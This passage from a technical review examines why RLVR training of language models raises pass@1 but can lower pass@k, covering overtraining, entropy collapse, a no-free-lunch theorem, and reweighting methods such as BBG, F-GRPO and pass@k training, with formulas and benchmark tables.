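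Pass rates on Minerva moved in much the same way in Yue and colleagues' data. After RLVR, more problems had pass rates near 1 and fewer had rates around 0.1 or 0.2, but the number of problems never solved also increased.

### The overtraining account

Much of RLVR's effort goes into problems that can no longer improve pass@k. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, make this precise by asking how much a small increase in a problem's pass rate p is worth. For pass@k, the answer is the slope of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ:

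k(1 − p)^(k−1)

At k = 1, the slope of pass@k with respect to the pass rate p is always 1, so the same gain in pass rate counts equally on every problem. At k = 256, the slope is 256 when p is 0, about 20 when p is 0.01, and only 0.0005 when p is 0.05. If the model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated pass rate is 1/8 and its estimated pass@256 is within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. A problem is therefore saturated for pass@256 long before GRPO stops producing groups with both correct and incorrect attempts on it.

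But one success in eight attempts is weak evidence about any particular problem. If the model's true pass rate on a problem is 0.002, it still gets at least one success in 1.6 percent of groups of eight, and its pass@256 is only 0.40. Some of the problems that look finished by this criterion are therefore ones that the model rarely solves and happened to solve by chance.

#### Twenty passes through MATH

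Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training problems for 20 epochs (complete passes through the data), using groups of eight answers. The share of groups with seven or eight correct answers rose from 16.0 to 64.3 percent. Between epochs 5 and 20, the success rate on the training problems rose from 68.7 to 77.1 percent, but accuracy on held-out MATH problems stayed at around 72 percent.

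They also measured the average over two harder benchmarks, Minerva and OlympiadBench:

| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| Epoch 5 | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| Epoch 20 | 37.7% | 70.6% |

The last 15 epochs cost about as much pass@256 as the first five and gained almost nothing in return.

This run used REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm, with rewards of +1 and −1 and a baseline averaged over past rewards. Under REINFORCE, an all-correct group pushes the model towards its own answers, whereas under GRPO it has no effect. GRPO still lowered pass@256 in the same study, so groups that mix correct and incorrect answers are evidently enough to cause the loss. GRPO lowered it from 96.2 to 93.0 percent on MATH-500 and from 53.3 to 46.7 percent on AIME 2025, while REINFORCE lowered it to 92.0 and 50.0 percent.

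#### Training on one pass-rate bucket at a time

To find out which training problems reduce success over many tries, Yuan and colleagues grouped problems by how many of their eight rollouts were correct, then trained separate models on the groups with 0, 1, 4 and 8 correct rollouts. Training only on problems with no correct rollouts raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Training on the other groups tended to lower it, with larger declines for groups with more correct rollouts.

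The result fits the overtraining account, but the results at either extreme don't carry over to GRPO, which provides no learning signal when all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong. These runs instead used signed rewards, with a reduced weight on correct answers. In the zero-success bucket, training could only push the model away from wrong answers it had just given, which spreads probability over the other answers it might give.

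That bucket also contains many problems the model can already solve. If a problem's pass@256 is 0.99, a group of eight attempts has no correct answer 87 percent of the time. Part of the gain may therefore come from making rare solutions more common, rather than from solving problems that were out of reach. Yuan and colleagues trained one model per setting, so small differences between buckets could be due to chance.

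### How training favours answers that are already likely

A low value for pass@k explains why training on nearly solved problems doesn't help, but not why performance on other problems gets worse. That happens partly because sampling reinforces common answers more than rare ones, even when both are correct.

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, derive the average effect of an update on a choice between several answers. Each answer v has a raw score, or logit, which the model converts into a probability π(v). If the advantage is the reward r(v) minus the pass rate p, their formula simplifies to

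average change in logit = η · π(v) · (r(v) − p)

where η is the learning rate. The factor π(v) appears because the model can only learn from an answer when it samples it.

Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 60 percent of the time and by method B 10 percent of the time, and gets it wrong the other 30 percent. Both methods always give the right answer, so p is 0.7. A's logit rises by 0.18η and B's by 0.03η, while the wrong answer's falls by 0.21η. Because A's logit rises six times as fast as B's, A gains all the probability that the wrong answer loses and a little of B's, even though B is always correct.

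This raises the pass rate on the problem itself, but it does harm if some other problem can be solved only by method B. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves that no pass rate would ever fall if every problem had its own separate set of probabilities and training followed the exact gradient. But a language model uses the same parameters for every problem, so a tendency it learns on one can carry over to the rest.

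Training can easily eliminate correct solutions that the model rarely samples. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) points out that at a pass rate of 0.01, a group of eight sampled answers contains no correct answer 92 percent of the time. GRPO then makes no correction for that problem, while updates from other problems keep changing the model. The rare solution may become too unlikely to sample before training has reinforced it often enough to preserve it.

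Zhou's measurements can't count as independent confirmation because the scores for the untrained model and one of three GRPO runs match Yue and colleagues' to the decimal, even though the stated training lengths differ. Yuan and colleagues' data provide better support. By epoch 20, their model no longer solved 152 held-out problems that the base model had solved at least once in 256 attempts. On 120 of these, the base model had succeeded at most four times, a pass rate below 2 percent.

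### Entropy and performance

The same process lowers entropy, the spread of the model's next-token probabilities. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a feedback loop in which reinforcing successful answers concentrates the distribution and the model then explores less, leaving an even narrower set of answers to reinforce.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured how closely this decline tracks improvement. They trained 11 models from four families without a KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73 percent and the models made 76 percent of their eventual gain. The relation between performance R and entropy H fitted the curve

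R = −a · e^H + b

where a and b are constants for a given set-up. The term e^H is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same entropy. When entropy reaches zero, e^H is 1 and performance can't exceed b − a. If the relation holds, a model that has used up its entropy has also used up its room for improvement, however many training steps remain.

Cui and colleagues also found that entropy falls, roughly, when tokens that are already likely tend to have high advantages. According to *ENVS* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, Cui's team observed this condition throughout training with four different algorithms. This makes sense because a model that is usually right gives most of its probability to tokens that lead to correct answers. Conversely, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that rewarding unlikely answers but not likely ones flattens the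 distribution and raises entropy.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse. *UloRL* (2025) attributes the collapse more specifically to overtraining on tokens in correct answers that the model already predicts with high confidence. Leaving those tokens out of training raised entropy in all three models tested, whereas ordinary training lowered it.

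Low entropy explains only part of the crossover. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's (from 0.6 to 0.9 on AMC 2023). Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. A higher temperature makes every token choice more random, but it doesn't specifically restore solutions that training has made unlikely. They also tested a KL penalty, which is meant to keep a model close to its starting point. With a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 was about the same as without the penalty, and pass@128 was much lower.

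The curve also does not prove that falling entropy causes the improvement. *Exploration vs Exploitation* describes the evidence as conflicting, since some researchers improved performance by minimizing entropy directly and others by preventing its collapse. Both results could hold on different problems, because concentrating probability on the most likely answer helps when that answer is correct but makes a rare correct answer even harder to sample.

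### The no-free-lunch theorem

Liu's paper, from October 2026, claims that the trade-off between pass@1 and pass@k is unavoidable. It proves this for a simplified model of RLVR. In that model, a policy is a set of weights w on a fixed list of strategies, and strategy j solves problem x with a fixed probability q. The pass rate on a problem is

p(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ · q(x, j)

The policy answers any problem by drawing a strategy according to the weights. Training multiplies each strategy's weight by e^(τf), where f is the strategy's average success over all problems and τ is the amount of training, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. This shifts weight from less successful strategies to more successful ones.

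The theorem assumes exclusive specialization, meaning that each strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can. Because the weights add up to 1, raising one strategy's weight means lowering another's, and the model then solves the problems that depend on that other strategy less often. Every gain in pass@1 therefore lowers the pass rate on at least one problem.

Suppose two strategies each have a weight of 0.5. The first always solves an easy problem and never a hard one. The second solves the hard problem one time in ten and never the easy one. The pass rates are then 0.5 on the easy problem and 0.05 on the hard one. If training moves the weights to 0.95 and 0.05, the pass rates become 0.95 and 0.005, close to the earlier example. The easy problem gains ten percentage points for each one lost on the hard problem. Liu calls this exchange rate a price. In general, every improvement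 on one problem requires a loss on another exactly when one can assign each problem a positive price such that the price-weighted sum of pass rates is the same for every strategy.

A loss on one problem isn't enough to make the pass@k curves cross, so Liu adds an assumption called fine coverage, which states that only strategies with below-average success can solve the problems the base model solves least often. Training reduces the weight of all these strategies, so the lowest pass rate falls further and the base model has the higher pass@k once k is large enough. The theorem gives no fixed value for that k, so a trained model that stays ahead up to k = 256 doesn't contradict it, because the curves might cross later.

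#### Where the theorem stops applying

Liu also gives examples in which the assumptions fail:

- *A near-generalist strategy.* Suppose the first of three strategies solves three problems with probabilities 1, 0.9 and 0.5, the second with 0.9, 1 and 0.5, and the third with 0.96, 0.96 and 1. Each strategy is the best at one problem. Shifting weight from the first two to the third in the right proportions still leaves one pass rate unchanged and raises the other two.
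- *Backup coverage.* If a generally successful strategy can also solve the hardest problems, they keep a reasonable pass rate. Some other problem may lose, but the base model need not overtake at large k.
- *Separate policies.* If the model can choose strategies independently for each problem, every pass rate can rise at once.

The last case matters most for language models. In Liu's model, the strategy weights are the same for every problem, so the choice of strategy doesn't depend on the question. A real language model can learn to use one approach for geometry problems and another for counting problems, but its shared parameters limit how well it can keep the two apart. It therefore lies somewhere between Liu's model and the case of separate policies, though nobody has measured where.

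The success probabilities are also fixed in the model, and training can't improve a strategy, combine two of them or add a new one. Liu concludes that reinforcement learning "cannot widen the reasoning frontier", but the model rules out most ways of widening it by assumption. The theorem shows that reweighting a fixed set of specialized strategies can reduce success over many tries, but it doesn't show whether RLVR does anything beyond reweighting.

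Exclusivity is a strict condition, since every strategy except one must have no chance on some problem. The proofs in Liu's appendix assume the opposite, that every strategy has some chance on every problem. A weaker version of the theorem avoids this conflict by requiring only that each strategy be much better than all the others on some of the problems. Experiments would have to show whether real models meet even this condition, and Liu makes no claim about any particular language model. The paper compares the theory with published pass@k curves, but it takes them from Zhou's table, so it uses the same figures that match Yue and colleagues'.

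A model can vary its wording more while using fewer strategies, so steady token entropy doesn't prove that rare solutions have survived. In one of Liu's examples, the entropy over strategies falls from 2.77 to 2.14 while the entropy over tokens rises from 6.85 to 7.27.

### Whether RLVR can add new solutions

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more efficiently without giving it new ones. They also found, using the base model's own probabilities, that it was quite likely to produce the trained models' answers, but they checked only two problems, with 16 answers each from the base and trained models. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a larger check, on 29 GSM8K problems for which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's single most likely answer was wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts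 at each. However, its pass@1 on these problems was already 23.5 percent, so they are an easy test of the claim.

Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a stronger model's solutions, rather than with RLVR, beat its base model at every k. Models of that size can therefore learn to solve more problems than their base versions do, so the limit Yue and colleagues observed with RLVR comes from how it explores.

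#### Problems that become solvable

Yuan and colleagues dispute the claim that RLVR adds nothing. They argue that a falling pass@256 is a net figure in which losses can hide gains. Of 976 held-out problems, their base model solved 711 at least once in 256 attempts and failed the other 265 every time. They then followed both sets through the REINFORCE run. The first two columns cover problems that the base model never solved, and the third covers those it did solve:

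| | Newly solved after epoch 2 | Newly solved after epoch 20 | No longer solved after epoch 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 70 | 38 | 152 |
| With at least 2 successes in 256 attempts | 27 | 17 | 91 |
| With at least 5 successes | 3 | 3 | 32 |

(For the lost problems, the successes are the base model's.)

Some of these changes are luck. If a problem's pass rate hasn't changed and the model solves it once across an earlier and a later set of 256 attempts each, the success is equally likely to fall in either set. Five successes would all fall in the later set only 3 percent of the time. But in a study of hundreds of problems, a few such coincidences will occur, so three cases are weak evidence of new ability.

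Without any real change, gains and losses would be about equally common, but there were four times as many losses overall, and ten times as many among problems with at least five successes. RLVR therefore almost certainly made some problems harder to solve, while the evidence that it brought others within reach is weaker. Even a real gain might reflect better formatting. Yuan and colleagues found that scores improved, for both the base model and trained models, when the checker accepted a correct answer in any marked box instead of one expected place, and they used this looser rule for their tests.

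#### Prolonged training

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) make the strongest opposing claim in *ProRL*, a paper from NVIDIA. They trained for much longer than usual and report reasoning strategies that are "inaccessible to base models, even under extensive sampling". As Yao and colleagues summarize it, *ProRL* argues that earlier studies stopped after a few hundred steps, before new abilities had time to develop.

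More training steps alone can't explain why ProRL's results differ from ordinary GRPO's. In Yue and colleagues' run, pass@256 was lower at step 450 than at step 150, and in Yuan and colleagues' it was lower after 20 epochs than after five. ProRL also changes the training itself, for example by periodically resetting the optimizer and the reference model that the policy must stay close to. Comparing it with ordinary GRPO therefore reveals little about the effect of training length alone.

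NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL's gains diminished after thousands of training steps, and that performance then stagnated or began to decline. BroRL, the company's next method, sampled many more rollouts per problem. Yue and colleagues had already found that going from 8 to 32 rollouts slightly improved pass@k at large k, though the base model still overtook the trained one.

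#### The two-stage view

Yao and colleagues try to reconcile the two camps. They argue that training first exploits what the model already does well, which can narrow its abilities, and later explores, which can widen them. They demonstrate this with three possible actions: a common one that earns a reward, a rare one that earns a larger reward, and one that earns nothing. At first, the common action becomes more likely and the unrewarded one less likely, while the rare action hardly changes because the model seldom samples it. Once the common action dominates, the average reward is close to what that action earns. The rare action then scores above average whenever the model samples it, so it becomes more likely and the common action starts to become less likely.

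The second stage depends on the rare action earning more, but a checker that gives every correct answer 1 point rewards rare and common solutions equally. Once the common solution always works, all rewards in a group are equal and training on the problem stops, leaving the rare solution as rare as before. Yao and colleagues reply that the weights used in repeated updates on the same batch can make equal rewards count differently. However, those weights only reflect how much the model has changed since it sampled the answers, not which answer is better.

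The second stage is more plausible if the actions are early steps in a solution. Suppose the usual opening leads to a correct answer 80 percent of the time and a rare one 95 percent of the time. The rare opening then earns more on average, even with rewards of 0 and 1, and the model can find it with long training. On a saturated problem, however, the usual opening almost never fails, so a rare one has little room to earn more and the second stage may never begin.

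Their experiments also complicate the picture. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH with GRPO, as Yuan and colleagues did, and pass@256 didn't fall on any of three maths competitions:

| Benchmark | Base, pass@1 | GRPO, pass@1 | Base, pass@256 | GRPO, pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMC 2023 | 40.4% | 60.4% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 13.6% | 22.6% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 6.4% | 9.2% | 46.7% | 46.7% |

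Yuan and colleagues saw a drop of 6.7 points on AIME 2025, which is only two of the 30 problems. The two groups' figures for the untrained model, 53.3 and 46.7 percent, differ by the same amount. Benchmarks this small can't settle the question, and the losses on Minerva, OlympiadBench and the 821 olympiad-level test problems are better evidence.

### What pass@k at large k measures

Pass@256 counts a problem as solved if at least one of 256 answers is correct, so lucky guesses can inflate it. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have a 64 percent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Lucky guesses are even more likely on multiple-choice tests. Yao and colleagues' base model reached 100 percent at k = 256 on questions from MMLU-Pro, which have up to ten options, but random guessing would do the same.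 GRPO lowered that figure to 90.6 percent while raising pass@1 from 28.1 to 40.1 percent. The drop mostly reflects the trained model repeating the same wrong answer to some questions, rather than a loss of knowledge.

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind every correct answer to the hardest GSM8K problems, those with pass rates above 0 but below 5 percent. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, 24 with at least one sound solution, and the trained model had solved 25, 23 with at least one sound solution. On AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the model could occasionally answer without any reasoning, and the curves still crossed on the remaining 18. Of the hardest problems that remained, the base model had a sound solution to five out of six and the trained model to four out of six. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the crossover, although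 these checks cover few problems.

Judging whether reasoning is sound is also difficult. Yue and colleagues print two base-model solutions as examples of correct reasoning, but one contains two arithmetic mistakes that cancel out. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model uses the right formula, but adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and then subtracts 805 instead of 905. Both numbers are 100 too low, so the model reaches the correct answer, 73, through a sound method and some luck.

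Failures are also ambiguous. If a model fails all 256 attempts at a problem, its pass rate could still be as high as 1.2 percent, the upper end of a 95 percent confidence range. A claim that a trained model has solved problems beyond the base model's reach is therefore weak if the base model got few attempts. With unlimited attempts, the base model would eventually produce any solution by chance, so "beyond reach" has no meaning without a limit on k, the number of attempts.

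How much the loss matters in practice depends on whether something can pick out the correct answer. A programmer with a good test suite can generate 256 programs and keep one that passes, so a fall in pass@256 means the programmer gets a working program less often. For a maths question with no known answer, a solution that turns up once in 256 attempts is of little use, because it would almost certainly lose a majority vote. Rare solutions also matter for further training. RLVR can reinforce a correct answer only if the model samples it, so a model that has lost its rare solutions has less to learn from when a developer moves it to harder problems.

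## Training methods that protect success over many tries

Ordinary RLVR tends to shift probability from rare solutions to common ones. Several methods try to keep the gain in pass@1 without losing the rare solutions. Most change how much each answer or problem counts in the update, while others keep the model near its starting point or control its entropy.

### Heavier weight on wrong answers

Zhu and colleagues (2025) proposed learning more from wrong answers than from correct ones. Their method multiplies the advantage of correct answers by a factor λ below 1. Leaving out the baseline, the update from one group is

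λ Σ_correct ∇ log π(y | x) − Σ_wrong ∇ log π(y | x)

In a group with six correct answers and two wrong ones, setting λ = 0.3 reduces the total weight of the correct answers from 6 to 1.8, while the total weight of the wrong answers stays at 2.

This should slow the narrowing, because making a wrong answer less likely frees probability for the alternatives. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*. If the model already gives an answer a high enough probability, a positive advantage for that answer lowers entropy and a negative one raises it.

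Yuan and colleagues tested the weighting with λ = 0.3 in their 20-epoch runs on MATH. On OlympiadBench, pass@256 was 78.5 percent before training. It fell to 68.7 percent after plain REINFORCE but only to 74.6 percent with the weighting, which prevented more than half of the decline. On MATH-500, pass@1 was 75.5 percent with or without the weighting.

Li and colleagues found no such benefit for Qwen3-4B-Base. With the weighting, the model averaged 46.6 percent for single answers and 73.6 percent for pass@32, compared with 47.2 and 74.0 for GRPO. They trained on a pool of 100,000 problems instead of repeating 7,500 problems 20 times, so there may have been less narrowing to prevent.

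### Stopping early and masking solved problems

Since much of the loss in pass@256 comes after pass@1 has levelled off, a developer can simply stop sooner. Another simple option is to mask solved problems, which means leaving them out of the update once enough of their eight answers are correct. Yuan and colleagues tried both, starting from the weighted method:

| Training | OlympiadBench, pass@1 | OlympiadBench, pass@256 | Minerva, pass@1 | Minerva, pass@256 |
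| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.5% | 78.5% | 24.4% | 80.9% |
| 20 epochs | 38.5% | 73.7% | 38.9% | 77.9% |
| Stop after 10 epochs | 37.3% | 74.9% | 37.6% | 78.3% |
| Stop after 5 epochs | 36.3% | 77.4% | 36.0% | 79.4% |
| Mask 8 correct | 36.5% | 77.6% | 32.6% | 80.2% |
| Mask 7 or more correct | 37.6% | 76.4% | 34.8% | 80.6% |
| Mask 6 or more correct | 37.9% | 77.2% | 35.0% | 80.8% |

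Stopping after five epochs recovers most of the lost pass@256 on OlympiadBench and half of it on Minerva. It lowers pass@1 by two to three points and takes a quarter of the training. Small differences in the table mean little, because the 20-epoch run's pass@256 on OlympiadBench is 73.7 percent there but 74.6 percent in the paper's main results.

Yuan and colleagues say that masking problems with six or more correct answers preserves nearly all of the pass@1 gain. That is true on OlympiadBench, but pass@1 fell by 3.9 points on Minerva and 2.9 points on MATH-500.

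GRPO already gets no learning signal from groups in which all eight answers are correct. For masking to have any effect, a developer using GRPO would have to mask groups with six or seven correct answers, which dynamic sampling keeps.

### Bayesian Boundary Gating

Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), Yuan and colleagues' main proposal, sets the mask's cutoff based on how much a problem can still add to pass@k. If the pass rate p were known, this would be the slope of pass@k with respect to p, k(1 − p)^(k−1). Training gives only a count of m correct answers out of n, so BBG averages the slope over the pass rates that could have produced that count.

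Before any attempts, BBG treats every pass rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After m successes in n attempts, Bayes' rule gives p a Beta(m + 1, n − m + 1) distribution, whose density is proportional to pᵐ(1 − p)^(n−m). The average slope under that distribution is the problem's weight:

u(m) = k · ∏ (n − m + j) / (n + 1 + j), for j = 1, …, k − 1

When m is 0, nearly everything in the product cancels, leaving

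u(0) = k(n + 1) / (n + k)

With n = 8 and k = 256, this is 256 × 9/264, or 8.73. One success reduces the weight to 0.27, and two or more reduce it below 0.01. The weights for the nine possible values of m add up to n + 1 = 9, so m = 0 has k/(n + k) = 256/264, or about 97 percent, of the total weight. Its share of an actual update also depends on how many problems have each number of successes.

This averaging partly accounts for lucky successes. Treating 1/8 as the true pass rate would give a problem with one success a slope of only about 4 × 10⁻¹³, whereas BBG gives it a weight of 0.27.

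Yuan and colleagues used k = 16, which spreads the weight more widely. Problems with 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes get weights of 6.0, 2.09, 0.66 and 0.19 respectively, and those with four or more get none. They combined these weights with λ = 0.3 and rewards of +1 and −1. When all eight sampled answers are wrong, BBG therefore makes all of them less likely, whereas GRPO would do nothing.

The benefit over GRPO appears at quite small numbers of attempts:

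| Attempts | MATH-500: base | GRPO | BBG | AIME 2025: base | GRPO | BBG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 64.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% | 7.4% | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| 2 | 76.2% | 81.7% | 81.6% | 11.4% | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 4 | 83.8% | 84.6% | 86.3% | 16.0% | 19.1% | 20.7% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 88.3% | 91.6% | 26.4% | 26.3% | 32.0% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 93.0% | 96.6% | 53.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

The rise from 53.3 to 63.3 percent on AIME 2025 amounts to three more problems solved out of 30, and each method had only one training run. On the three larger benchmarks, BBG's pass@256 was between 0 and 0.4 points above the base model's. These results support the claim that BBG prevents the loss of success over many tries, but they are little evidence that it extends what the model can solve.

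The tradeoff is lower pass@1. BBG scored 37.1 percent on OlympiadBench, compared with 39.6 for GRPO, and 37.1 percent on Minerva, compared with 39.4 for weighting wrong answers alone. BBG can also require more sampling, because each step needs 512 problems with a nonzero weight, and which problems qualify isn't known until the model has answered them.

### Shrinking updates on easy problems

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, reduce the weight of easy problems more gently. They multiply every GRPO advantage in a group by

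g = (1 − c/G)^γ

where c is the number of correct answers and γ is usually 0.5. Under plain GRPO, a group with one correct answer in eight and a group with seven get equally large updates if the contrast between right and wrong answers is the same. F-GRPO multiplies these updates by 0.94 and 0.35, so the harder problem counts 2.6 times as much.

Their argument starts from groups that produce an update but miss a rare correct solution. If the model solves a problem with probability p and finds the rare solution with probability τ, this happens with probability

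(1 − τ)^G − (p − τ)^G − (1 − p)^G

At p = 0.9 and τ = 0.02, the chance that a group causes an update but misses the rare solution is 18 percent for groups of 2, 49 percent for 8, 59 percent for 16 and 8 percent for 128. The risk is highest for medium-sized groups because very small groups often get identical rewards, which produce no update, and very large ones usually include the rare solution.

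Training Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR gave a similar pattern. These are averages over six maths benchmarks:

| Training | Group size | pass@1 | pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO | 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO | 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO | 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
| F-GRPO | 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% |
| GRPO, lower learning rate | 8 | 37.8% | 69.2% |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 8 | 37.2% | 72.0% |

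F-GRPO with groups of 8 did about as well as GRPO with groups of 32, but much of the benefit may come from smaller updates. F-GRPO shrinks the average advantage, and when Plyusov and colleagues lowered GRPO's learning rate to match, pass@256 rose by 5.1 points, compared with 6.2 for F-GRPO. That leaves about one point on each measure to attribute to the weighting itself. The KL penalty also improved pass@256 in their experiments, whereas Yue and colleagues found that it lowered pass@128.

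F-GRPO seems to avoid BBG's loss of pass@1. Plyusov and colleagues added its weighting to GRPO, DAPO and a third algorithm on each of three models. Average maths pass@256 rose in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 8.1 points, and pass@1 stayed level or improved.

They also trained a model on mazes in which only one path counted as correct. F-GRPO with γ = 0.5 raised pass@256 from 67–77 percent to 76–97 percent, depending on group size. Since there were no alternative solutions to preserve, the weighting must also have helped the model keep or gain the ability to solve some mazes at all.

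### Rewarding sets of answers

Pass@k can also serve as the reward itself. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, consider every possible set of k answers from a group. A set earns 1 if it contains at least one correct answer and 0 otherwise. An answer's advantage is the average advantage of the sets it belongs to. With w wrong answers in a group of G, the average reward of a set and its standard deviation are

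R̄ = 1 − C(w, k) / C(G, k) and σ = √(R̄(1 − R̄))

and the advantages of correct and wrong answers are

A₊ = (1 − R̄) / σ

A₋ = (1 − R̄ − C(w − 1, k − 1) / C(G − 1, k − 1)) / σ

Take four answers of which one is correct, and let k = 2. Three of the six possible pairs contain the correct answer, so R̄ and σ are both 0.5. The correct answer belongs only to successful pairs and gets +1. Each wrong answer belongs to three pairs, one of them successful, which gives it (1/3 − 1/2)/0.5 = −0.33. The other possible groups work out as follows:

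| Correct answers out of 4 | GRPO: correct, wrong | Pass@2 training: correct, wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +1.73, −0.58 | +1.00, −0.33 |
| 2 | +1.00, −1.00 | +0.45, −0.45 |
| 3 | +0.58, −1.73 | 0, 0 |

With three correct answers out of four, every pair contains at least one correct answer, so all pairs earn the same reward and the learning signal disappears. This happens whenever a group has fewer than k wrong answers. With groups of 32 and k = 8, a problem stops contributing once 25 answers are correct. Pass@k training therefore makes problems saturate sooner.

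Other versions give wrong answers different amounts of credit. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a wrong answer a fraction of a correct answer's reward, depending on how many other answers are correct, and proves that the gradient is right on average. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) analyses a version with k equal to the group size, which credits an answer only if the group would fail without it, so the gradient is nonzero only when exactly one answer is correct. For a group of eight, the probability of this is highest at a pass rate of 1/8, where it is 39 percent.

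Chen, Qin and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on logic puzzles and then tried ordinary training after pass@k training:

| Training | 7B, pass@1 | 7B, pass@k | 32B, pass@1 | 32B, pass@k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.7% | 10.1% | 10.9% | 21.6% |
| Ordinary | 12.9% | 21.3% | 45.2% | 56.0% |
| Pass@k | 17.9% | 29.8% | 44.5% | 57.4% |
| Pass@k, then ordinary | 30.8% | 40.6% | 46.8% | 57.9% |

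The two-stage recipe helped both models, but the 7-billion-parameter model's large gain came largely from cryptography puzzles, where its pass@1 was 1.2 percent after ordinary training and 96.9 percent after both stages. The larger model reached 95.8 percent on these puzzles with ordinary training alone and gained only 1.6 points overall from the extra stage. The puzzles were hard for both models at the start, so the experiment doesn't test saturated training sets.

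Random credit for wrong answers does not explain the benefit. When Chen, Qin and colleagues marked 10, 30 or 50 percent of wrong answers as correct, both measures got worse as the share increased.

#### Why pass@k training can lower pass@1

For any single problem, the gradients of pass@k and pass@1 point in the same direction, so training on one should improve the other. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) explains how the two can conflict over a whole training set. Training on pass@k multiplies each problem's pass@1 gradient by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the chance of solving the problem in one try, and this gives hard problems more weight. If an update that helps the hard problems hurts the easy ones, average pass@1 can fall.

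Suppose increasing one parameter raises the pass rates of nine problems that start at 0.9 and lowers the pass rate of a tenth, which starts at 0.05, by the same amount. Pass@1 training increases the parameter because the nine gains outweigh the one loss. Pass@8 training decreases it because each of the nine easy problems has a weight below 0.000001, while the hard one has a weight of 5.6. *RSPO* (2025) identifies where the weight exceeds 1, which for k = 8 means pass rates below about 26 percent. Problems with higher pass rates count less than they do in pass@1 training.

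Barakat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 in five runs of 500 steps each. On MATH-500, pass@8 rose by 1.65 points and pass@1 fell by 2.40. The cosine between the pass@1 and pass@8 gradients, which is positive when they point in broadly the same direction, fell from +0.03 to −0.25. Pass@1 improved in the puzzle experiments, so the two objectives don't always conflict. They conflict when the hard problems need changes that harm the easier ones.

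#### Whether pass@k is a suitable training target

Yu (2025) argues in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR* that pass@k is useful for diagnosing a model but unsuitable as a training objective. On each problem, it only multiplies the pass@1 gradient by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the chance that a single try succeeds, so it adds no new direction to explore. The signal vanishes when the model always succeeds, because the multiplier is then zero. It also vanishes when the model almost never succeeds, since most groups of sampled answers contain no correct one and produce no gradient, even though the multiplier is large.

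Reweighting a problem does not change the direction of that problem's own update, but it does change the direction of the combined update across a training set, as Barakat and colleagues' experiment shows. Reweighting can therefore improve pass@k even while pass@1 falls.

These methods deliberately let the training signal vanish on easy problems, since problems the model already solves can't add to pass@k. This is a drawback only for a developer who also wants to make nearly reliable answers fully reliable. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) makes the same point about groups with too few wrong answers, where success within k attempts is already guaranteed.

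The objection is strongest for the hardest problems. Neither pass@k training nor GRPO can reinforce a solution that the model never samples. BBG gets a signal from all-wrong groups by pushing the model away from its failures, but this doesn't indicate where a correct answer might be. Yu therefore recommends methods that explicitly encourage exploration. The two-stage puzzle results suggest a more limited role for pass@k, as a temporary target that helps the model find solutions, which ordinary training then makes reliable.

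### Keeping hard problems close to the base model

Zhou, in the study of pass@k inversion (the fall of a trained model's pass@k below its base model's), proposes leaving hard problems out of ordinary training. Every 100 steps, the method has the original model answer each problem eight times. If at least one answer is correct, the problem gets the usual GRPO update. Otherwise the loss is only a KL penalty that holds the model close to its original behaviour on that problem:

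L(x) = m(x) · L_GRPO(x) + (1 − m(x)) · β · KL(π_θ ‖ π₀)

Here m(x) is 1 or 0 depending on that test, π₀ is the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The test protected about 70 percent of problems in the main configuration.

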